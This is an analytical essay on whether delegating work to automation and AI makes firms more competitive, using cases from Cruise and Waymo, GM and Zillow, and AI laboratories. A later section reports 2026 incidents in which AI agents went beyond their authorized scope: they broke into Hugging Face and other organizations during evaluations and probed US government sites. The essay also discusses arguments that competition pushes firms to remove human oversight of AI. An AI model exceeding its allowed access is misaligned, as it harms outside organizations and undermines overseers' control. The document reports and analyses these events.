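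Pace determines how many people encounter a fault before the company fixes it. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 500,000 miles. In a fleet of fifty taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, it will occur about five times a year. In a fleet of three million private cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year, it will occur about 60,000 times. The larger fleet would also expose the fault within minutes, which is the best argument for Tesla's approach. But early exposure helps only if the company recognizes the fault and can fix it quickly, and Waymo's school bus recall shows that even a careful company may not manage this.

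The clearest difference between Cruise and Waymo is that Cruise was not candid. EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* reports that Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". If Cruise had been more open, it might still have lost its permits, since the department also judged its cars unsafe, but it would have had a better chance of getting them back.

### Four companies and a lot of luck

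Four companies are too few to show that safety causes success. Even if safety had no effect, the safest of the four would be the most successful one time in four by chance. Caution also doesn't guarantee the lead, since Zoox, which accepted the constraints of an exemption, only began charging for rides in 2026.

Waymo also had more time and money than most of its rivals. It had Alphabet's backing and raised $2.25 billion from outside investors in 2020 alone. A company that can lose money for fifteen years can afford to open one city at a time, so wealth may have caused both Waymo's caution and its success. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cruise took more risks despite having the backing of General Motors, which is also a large company.

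The companies also differ in technology and business model. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distances with lasers, along with radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. If Tesla's robotaxis have spread slowly because cameras alone are not reliable enough, the cause is an engineering choice rather than carelessness about safety. Unlike Cruise, Tesla can survive a failed robotaxi business because it can also earn money from cars that their owners drive.

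It was chance that the San Francisco accident involved a Cruise taxi. Waymo was operating there too, and the hit-and-run driver could have thrown the woman in front of one of its cars instead. Nobody knows whether that car would have dragged her. But Cruise was responsible for filing a false report afterward.

### Industries with no license to lose

Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in this industry as "small but helpful", but they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license. If they are right about the license, the regulator's role was not small, and the case is better evidence about markets where a regulator can stop a company than about market forces alone.

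Whether a company gains by expanding early depends on the size of the penalty for a crash. In an invented example, a robotaxi company earns an extra $50 million a year by expanding before its software is ready, but this adds 2 percentage points to its yearly chance of a serious crash. If a crash brings only a $2 million fine, the added risk costs an average of $40,000 a year, and the company should expand. If the company would lose a license worth $5 billion, the average cost is $100 million a year, and it should wait. A suspension can raise *b* above 100%, because the company may lose far more than its victims did.

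A penalty this large also gives a company a strong reason to hide a crash. California's regulators learned of the dragging because another agency knew about it. If that agency had not known, the power to suspend Cruise might have encouraged concealment more than safety. Licensing protects the public best when regulators receive crash data automatically and punish a false report more severely than an honest one.

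Most companies that hand work to AI don't face this kind of regulation. Banks, airlines and hospitals need permission to operate, but a bank is unlikely to lose its license because its chatbot gave poor answers. The payroll vendor needs no permit to release an update and could drop human review without telling anyone. After a leak, its clients might leave or sue, but no official could order it within 22 days to put an engineer back in charge.

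## Earlier bets on automation: General Motors and Zillow

It may take years to learn whether Tesla's robotaxis and Klarna's assistant succeed, but the results of two older bets on automation are already known. In the 1980s General Motors (GM), later the owner of Cruise, spent heavily on robots to catch up with Japanese carmakers. From 2018 to 2021 Zillow, an American property website, bought houses at prices based on a machine-learning model. Each company can be compared with a rival in the same business, GM with Toyota and Zillow with Opendoor.

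GM's robots were industrial automation, not AI. They repeated programmed movements and did not take over any decisions from managers, so they are weak evidence about delegating decisions to AI, but better evidence about what a company has to change before expensive technology pays off.

### General Motors' robots

Imports rose from 15.2% of American car sales in 1970 to 28.3% in 1986 (Katz, Kochan and Keefe, *Industrial Relations and Productivity in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, 1987). Many American executives attributed Japan's low prices to cheap labor, which robots could match. The Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes GM's chairman, Roger Smith, as saying in 1980 that automation "came along just in time to save us."

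According to the University of Texas, GM spent $42 billion on building and re-equipping factories between 1980 and 1987. Robots accounted for only part of that spending. The showpiece was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, which carry parts or car bodies around a factory (University of Texas' *GM's Plants*).

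Some of Hamtramck's robots damaged each other or smashed the cars. Others fitted the wrong parts or sprayed paint everywhere, and the guided vehicles kept breaking down. The University of Texas' *Results*, which relies on press reports, adds that the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so they couldn't adjust the robots soon enough. A software company has a similar problem when its AI agents write more code than its reviewers can read.

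In November 1986, the Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest and most automated plants employed substantially more people and were less productive than many older factories owned by GM's American competitors. "The software has been a problem," Smith conceded. GM had planned to build its next family cars without a conventional assembly line, using guided vehicles to carry each body between workstations. When faults in the computers and vehicles threatened the schedule, GM went back to a conventional line.

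### The low-tech plant at Fremont

The same newspaper reported that GM's most productive American plant, which also had the best quality, was relatively "low tech." The plant, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI) in Fremont, California, was a joint venture with Toyota. It began building cars in December 1984 in a factory that GM had closed two years earlier. A senior GM manager there estimated that it was 10% to 20% less automated than a typical GM compact-car plant.

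About 85% of the first 2,200 hourly workers came from the old factory, which had a reputation for strikes and absenteeism. Toyota's managers replaced more than 80 job classifications for production workers with one, organized people into small teams, and promised to lay nobody off unless the company's survival was at stake. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* notes that workers also had more power to stop the line when they saw a fault.

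*The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1995) describes how in 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared NUMMI with GM's old Fremont factory, GM's Framingham plant and Toyota's Takaoka plant. The old Fremont factory had used 43.1 hours of labor per car in 1978, while NUMMI used 20.8 and Takaoka 18.

Some of that difference arose because Framingham's cars took more work to build. After Krafcik adjusted for size, options, welding and rest breaks, Framingham's figure fell from 40.7 hours to 30.8, compared with 19.6 at NUMMI. A little over half of the gap between those two plants remained.

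Krafcik did not adjust for every factor that could have helped NUMMI. Toyota designed its cars to be easy to assemble, and NUMMI's workers had recently been unemployed and were afraid of losing their jobs again. The head of the union's bargaining committee didn't think fear could explain the results, because other plants had laid people off without any such improvement.

Halving the labor needed to build a car doesn't make a company more competitive if it can't sell the cars. NUMMI's Chevrolet sold slowly, and in 1988 the plant ran at about 59% of capacity. It still hadn't broken even by 1991.

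### Robots with and without reorganized work

Krafcik's study of four plants grew into an international one. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) covers 62 plants making ordinary cars. It counts labor hours per car, adjusted for differences such as size and options, and owner-reported defects that the assembly plant could have caused.

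They also scored each plant on how it organized work. A "lean" plant keeps few spare parts and little space for repairs, so faults show up at once, and it trains teams of workers to find and fix them. A "mass production" plant keeps large stocks as a buffer and leaves inspection to specialists. MacDuffie and Krafcik then divided the plants at the average organization score and the average level of automation, about 24% of direct production steps.

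| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| More automated, lean | 22 | 49 |
| More automated, mass production | 30 | 79 |
| Less automated, lean (very few plants) | 35 | 73 |
| Less automated, mass production | 41 | 104 |

Even among mass production plants, the more automated ones used 11 fewer hours per car, so the common lesson that technology helps only when a company also changes how people work is a little too strong. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that moving from very little automation to a moderate amount helped any plant, but going further seemed to help only lean ones. The six best plants in the study, all Japanese-owned, had automated 36% of their steps. A group with high productivity but poor quality had automated almost as much, 32%, but scored less than half as high on organization.

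Hours per car also leave out the cost of the robots. Suppose an hour of labor costs $25 and a plant builds 200,000 cars a year. Cutting 11 hours per car would save $55 million a year. At that rate, a $500 million factory would take about nine years to pay for itself, before interest. A plant can therefore look more productive after automating and still be a bad investment.

The study compared plants at a single point in time, so good management may have caused both the lean organization and the good results. An earlier paper from the same research, Krafcik and Roos (1988), in *High Performance Manufacturing*, covered 54 plants in 15 countries and found that production management policy predicted performance better than any other factor they measured. That finding doesn't establish causation either, but NUMMI provides some evidence, since Toyota changed the management there but hired most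 of the workers from the old factory.

The lean plants' most relevant practice for oversight was moving inspection from specialists to the people doing the work, who could catch a fault before it reached the next station. A company that copied them with AI would have the engineer who directs an agent test its work as it went along, instead of sending that work to a separate reviewer and waiting in her queue.

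Cusumano reports in *Manufacturing Innovation* that Toyota was already more productive than American carmakers in the 1960s, so GM's robots can't have caused its weakness against Toyota, though they also failed to fix it. At the start of the 1990s, GM announced that it would close 21 North American plants and cut more than 70,000 jobs. GM would probably have lost a lot of sales because of poor designs and old habits on the factory floor even if every robot had worked.

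Most of what went wrong at Hamtramck seems to have happened because GM moved too fast and managed the project poorly. It installed hundreds of new machines in a new factory at once. Toyota, according to the GM manager at NUMMI, perfected small automated cells and expanded them gradually. GM could have taken that approach with the robots it had.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow's model was closer to modern AI, and it helped make real decisions. For years the company had published "Zestimates," automated estimates of what millions of American homes were worth. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them, a practice the industry calls iBuying.

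In February 2021 Zillow began inviting the owners of more than 500,000 homes to sell at the Zestimate, its model's estimate of a home's value, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). If an owner accepted, an inspector visited the house before Zillow paid. For its other offers, Zillow combined the Zestimate with facts from the owner and the prices of comparable homes nearby, then evaluated the property in person, according to CNN's *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* (2021). People therefore checked each house, but they started from the model's estimate.

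That spring Zillow Offers was making more money than expected, but it was buying too few homes to reach its annual target and falling behind Opendoor, the market leader. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that the executive in charge told staff, "This is code red." The company responded with Project Ketchup, under which it offered well above what its algorithm and analysts estimated homes were worth.

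Zillow's purchases rose from about 3,800 houses in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third, according to Views by the Bay (2021), a blog that quotes the Journal's article. On October 18 Zillow stopped making new offers, blaming a shortage of workers to renovate the houses it had already bought, and two weeks later it closed its home-buying business.

Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. By then it owned around 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy 8,200 more (RISMedia, 2021).

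### The winner's curse

The winning bidder tends to have overestimated the value of what they bought, a problem known as the winner's curse. A company can lose money this way even if its model is right on average.

Suppose a set of houses are each worth $300,000. The buyer's unbiased model values a third of them at $280,000, a third at $300,000 and a third at $320,000. The owners know their houses better than the model does, and accept any offer of at least $300,000. Those offered $280,000 refuse, so the buyer gets the other two thirds, at an average price of $310,000.

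The buyer can protect itself by offering less than its estimate, but then it buys fewer houses.

| Policy on 300 houses | Houses bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer $20,000 below the estimate | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Offer the estimate | 200 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Offer $20,000 above the estimate | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million |

Raising offers from the estimate to $20,000 above it increases purchases by half and triples the loss. In reality, some owners will accept less than their house is worth in return for a quick and certain sale, and iBuyers make their money from these owners. Competition reduces that profit. If two companies bid for the same house, the owner picks the higher offer, so each company wins most often when its own model overestimates the house's value.

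Errors of this size are realistic. In early 2022 Zillow reported a median error of 6.9% in its Zestimates for homes not on the market, which is about $21,000 on a $300,000 house. The estimates it used to make offers also drew on information from owners and home visits, so they should have been more accurate.

The usual test of such a model wouldn't reveal the problem. A manager who compared its estimates with the true values of all 300 houses would find an average error of zero. To find the problem, she would have to look only at the houses whose owners had said yes. *Inside Zillow's misadventures in iBuying* (Blake, 2021) describes an Arizona house that had been listed at $342,000 for 25 days without selling. The agent was advising his client to consider a lower price when Zillow stepped in. Every other buyer in the area had already turned that price down. A pricing model needs this kind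 of information, but an owner who is eager to sell has no reason to mention it.

### How much was the model's fault?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated." He was at least partly right, since Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for months later, after repairs, in a market that the pandemic had made unusual. But a forecasting error is also easier for a chief executive to admit than a plan to outbid a rival. If Zillow knowingly paid more than its model and its analysts advised, it would have overpaid for some houses even with a perfect model.

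The loss was so large largely because Zillow bought houses so quickly. Spread over the third quarter's purchases, the $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 a house. If Zillow had overpaid by the same amount per house but bought only 3,800 houses, as it had in the previous quarter, it would have written down about $120 million. Zillow also had a weak link of the kind that limits software teams. It couldn't renovate and resell houses as fast as it bought them, so they sat unsold while prices moved.

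Debt did less direct damage, with interest costing the home-buying segment about $16 million in the third quarter, under 4% of its $422 million loss. But Zillow told investors that the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which "would require too much equity capital," as ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported.

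The segment had also never made a profit, and it would have lost about $118 million in the quarter even without the write-down. A more accurate model would have reduced Zillow Offers' losses but might not have made it profitable.

Giving the AI too much autonomy therefore seems to have been a minor cause. Inspectors visited the houses, analysts had their own views on prices, and managers overrode both the analysts and the model in ways that increased the risk. Requiring a person to approve every offer wouldn't have helped if that person had a target of buying more houses. Limiting how many houses Zillow could own until it had resold the earlier ones would have helped a lot, and a computer could have enforced that limit.

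Zillow could afford the mistake because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its main business, selling advertising and services to estate agents, made $130 million before tax in the same quarter.

### Opendoor in the same market

Opendoor faced the same turn in prices that autumn and did better. American Banker's *Zillow’s zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble* cites an analysis by Mike DelPrete, who studies the industry. In Atlanta, Opendoor was listing homes for 6.5% more than it had paid, and Zillow for 1.3% more. In Phoenix, Opendoor's margin had shrunk, but it was still selling houses for more than it paid. The comparison covers only two cities over a short period, and the margins don't account for repairs, interest and selling costs. Still, the market alone can't explain Zillow's losses if a rival in the same cities was avoiding them.

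RealTrends attributed the difference between Zillow and Opendoor to pricing, and argued that good pricing requires people as well as an algorithm. That would favor more human judgment. But Zillow had people too, and Opendoor was not a cautious firm. It bought more homes than Zillow, which was trying hard to catch up.

Opendoor's results in 2021 showed only that its pricing was good enough for a market that turned slightly against it, though a manager that November could easily have concluded that the company had shown how to automate home buying safely. In 2022 mortgage rates rose sharply and house prices fell in many of the places where Opendoor owned homes. It reported a loss of about $1.4 billion for the year, more than twice what Zillow had expected to lose on its overpriced houses. Offerpad, a smaller company that had also stayed in the business, lost money that year too.

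## AI laboratories that delegate to their own models

AI laboratories delegate more of their work to AI than most companies do, and few companies have ever grown as fast. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This growth is the best current evidence that bold delegation makes a firm more competitive. But Anthropic sells the same AI that it delegates to, so its revenue could have risen sharply as Claude improved even if its own engineers had never used it.

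### How much the laboratories hand over

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

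Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) doubted an earlier claim of this kind, that Claude was then writing 90% of the company's code. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a range of 70% to 90%. Fortune compared this with about 30% at Microsoft, though Microsoft's figure was nine months older. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, which may not be comparable with Anthropic's share of merged lines.

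These percentages don't measure autonomy, because Claude's share is the same whether engineers read every line it writes or none. A better indication is that Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and people who check less carefully also make fewer corrections.

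In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, saying that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

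Anthropic has also delegated some code review to Claude, which now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that ordered its output doubled. Anthropic doesn't report how many changes a person still reads, so outsiders can't tell how much human oversight has declined.

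### The case that delegation pays

The argument for an edge is that delegation helps a laboratory build better models sooner, and that better models win customers.

Some evidence supports the claim about speed. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

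Customers seem to pay for the newest models. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers will apparently pay a lot for a small lead, since open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

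Anthropic tells investors that speed matters. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Yeni Safak quotes a further warning that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. A prospectus lists everything that might go wrong, so this doesn't show that caution has hurt Anthropic yet, although its managers know more than outsiders about the effects of its safeguards.

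Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly as it has delegated more work to its own models. The revenue figures below come from the company's prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Multiple of the same period a year earlier | Share of merged code written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 | Low single digits |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 | Rising after Claude Code's launch in February |
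| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 14.0 | Over 80% by May |

News reports often give a run rate instead, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that the figure was approaching $70 billion.

One unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That now looks plausible, because The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion from the amended prospectus, or about $68 billion a year. OpenAI has not published accounts that would allow the same check.

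### Other explanations for the growth

Anthropic's revenue had already grown more than ninefold in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of the company's merged code, so delegation can't have caused that growth. Delegation may have helped to sustain it, since multiplying revenue by 14 is much harder starting from $1.16 billion, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2025, than from $41 million.

The more basic problem is that a better Claude raises both sales and delegation. Customers buy more of it because it can do more of their work, and Anthropic's engineers delegate more of their own work to it for the same reason. Sales and delegation would therefore rise together even if delegation did not increase sales.

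Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) attributes Anthropic's rise to its early focus on training models to write code, which attracted business customers. Anthropic also had help from Amazon and Google, which are among its largest shareholders, supply much of its computing power and resell its models. A laboratory more cautious about delegating to its own models might have grown almost as fast with the same product and backers.

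Knowing whether delegation makes the models themselves improve faster would help separate these explanations. In the system card (technical report) it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic finds no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

This is compatible with staff producing four times as much on their own projects. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that works much like the weak-link formula for software:

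$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on the work that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI makes half of the process four times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.6 times as fast. If AI made that half instantaneous, the whole process would only double in speed.

The poll and the code count probably exaggerate *k* as well. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than poll respondents thought. Demirer and colleagues found a similar rise in lines of code among developers with interactive agents, but those developers' releases rose by only 20%.

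Choosing what to work on is one part of research that AI has not taken over. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's actual next move 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Claude may help researchers avoid some detours, but it would often have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

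A doubling is a large effect to rule out, though. If delegation made Anthropic's models improve 1.3 times as fast, the company would have a large advantage over a rival that held back from delegating, and the system card's finding could still be true.

Anthropic cannot be compared with a major rival that delegates little, because OpenAI and Google also delegate heavily. Google also earns so much from advertising and cloud computing that its total revenue shows little about how it writes code. According to Yeni Safak, none of the three has kept the lead in paid models for long.

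The laboratories' customers may be getting much of the benefit. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. According to Morningstar data, the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. When every laboratory becomes more efficient at once, competition can lead them all to pass the savings on to customers, so that none gains an edge over the others.

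Anthropic's profits are also less impressive than its revenue. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports in its headline a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. That figure is a poor guide to the business because most of it is an accounting charge caused by investors valuing the company more highly.

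### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

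OpenAI disclosed further incidents in September, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The harm seems to have been slight. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

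| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |

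OpenAI's second pause ended on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. It said it had tested its defenses and fixed the weaknesses it found. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither had verified the fixes.

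The pauses were short compared with the time a model spends on sale. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, an 11-day delay takes up about 6% of that period. A laboratory also has to keep paying for its computers during a pause. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, or about $190 million a day. If an 11-day pause left everything those payments cover idle, it would waste about $2.1 billion. The real cost would be far lower, because the laboratory would still use many of its computers to serve customers while training was paused. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more, but nobody outside the company knows how well it would have sold.

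These incidents resulted from developing powerful agents with inadequate controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not doing the work of a laboratory's engineers, so the incidents don't show what happens when a laboratory delegates that work to AI. A bank that uses Claude to write code would not have to pause training after such an incident.

The danger more specific to internal delegation comes from models helping build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a model could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Such a flaw might cause no trouble for years, in which case it would not affect 2026 revenue.

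### Did customers, investors or regulators punish them?

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when the incidents occurred. Revenue rose by 47%, compared with about 145% in the second quarter, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion.

Customers may have been reacting to the incidents, but Mowshowitz offers more ordinary explanations. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, its Fable models had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Any customers who moved to OpenAI were moving to the company behind the Hugging Face attack.

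OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost revenue either, if the press reports are right. They put its run rate at just over $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September. A rise of about 75% in seven weeks is so large that the two figures may not measure the same revenue.

Anthropic kept most of its large customers and gained many more. By September 30 it had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. These measures are slow to reflect departures, however. A customer that spent $100,000 by June and left in July would still count among the 11,900.

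*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that in October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Its shares began trading on November 19. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, which again valued the company at about $2 trillion. Like Tesla's share price, this reflects investors' hopes, but it shows that the summer's breaches had not cut Anthropic off from cheap capital.

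Regulators did much less to the laboratories than California did to Cruise. OpenAI's pauses were its own decision, made under pressure from lawmakers and experts. The day after OpenAI announced its second pause, Condon quoted President Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Three days later, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord, which has no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. Reuters reported on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An investigation can end in penalties, but unlike a permit suspension, it doesn't stop a company from training or selling models in the meantime.

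The organizations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in any test, so at least some of the harm fell on outsiders. The laboratories also bore losses from the pauses, the repairs and the shelved model, and they could afford to bear more. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to compensate the victims of almost any ordinary breach.

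In a catastrophe, however, even a company this rich would bear only part of the damage, just as the payroll vendor with $3 million would bear only part of the loss from a $10 million leak. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports a warning in the prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover a catastrophe.

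## Why firms might race even if boldness does not pay

Firms can race to give AI more autonomy even if it brings them no advantage, because managers usually decide how much to delegate before anyone has measured the results. But most people who fear such a race make the stronger claim that greater autonomy will give firms an advantage once AI is good enough.

### The argument from natural selection

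*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI. Natural selection works, even without genes, on any population where members differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks is mostly concerned with selection among AI systems, but he expects competition between companies to drive it.

In one explicitly hypothetical story, people begin by checking an AI's work carefully. After they have corrected nothing for months or years, their company removes the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to give AI this much autonomy lose to those that do.

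*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) likewise predicts that companies keeping strict human oversight will fall far behind, perhaps far enough to become uncompetitive. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors will prefer companies that can grow without people. Employers also have to pay taxes and meet safety rules for their staff but not for their AI. When people expect AI to take over a skill, they stop learning it, which would eventually leave fewer people able to check the AI.

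The payroll vendor illustrates the argument at its strongest. Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to review each change. If the AI needs ten hours to write a change, review adds 5% to the total time. If a later AI writes it in two minutes, review takes up 30 of the 32 minutes, and a rival that skips review finishes each change sixteen times as fast. The vendor could hire more reviewers, but unlike its rival, it would then pay more in wages with every change.

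Reviewers may also contribute less as AI improves. Hendrycks compares a group of people and far more capable AIs to a jury of adults and toddlers. Vaccaro and colleagues found a milder effect in their experiments, with performance falling when a person was added to an AI that did better alone than the person did. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. A reviewer who finds one fault a year has little reason to look hard, and her employer can't easily tell whether she is looking.

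All of this depends on AI becoming that capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety, but his evidence concerns how developers build AI. People could inspect the rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whereas later deep learning systems are more capable and much harder to understand. Developers evidently gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't follow that a business earns more when it stops checking what its AI produces.

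Recent progress has been fast enough that the assumption about oversight seems the weaker one. Firms with strict oversight may well lose, but firms that use the lighter kinds Narayanan and Kapoor describe may not. If the payroll vendor's engineer reads only the riskiest tenth of changes, the average change takes five minutes instead of 32, including three minutes of review. The rival with no review is still 2.5 times as fast, but that helps it only if customers want more changes than the vendor can already supply.

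### Belief and the stock market

Developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A manager who trusted them might have raced to keep up with rivals when there was no advantage to gain. Investors can add to the pressure. If a company's shares jump after it announces that AI has made half its staff unnecessary, executives at other companies have a reason to announce the same, whether or not AI can do the work.

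This seems to have happened at Block, the payments company behind Cash App and Square. On February 26, 2026, Block announced it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, leaving just under 6,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI and predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, as Angelo reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (2026). Block's shares rose 22% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026).

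Block gave investors other news that day. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) reports that adjusted earnings were one cent a share above analysts' forecasts and revenue was slightly below them. Those results can hardly explain such a jump in the share price. Block also raised its profit outlook, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Block (XYZ) Surges 25% After Slashing Workforce by Over 40%*. The higher outlook could explain much more of the jump, but it presumably included the savings on wages from the layoffs.

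Investors may have welcomed the saving without believing the explanation. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described widespread cynicism about companies that present ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI.

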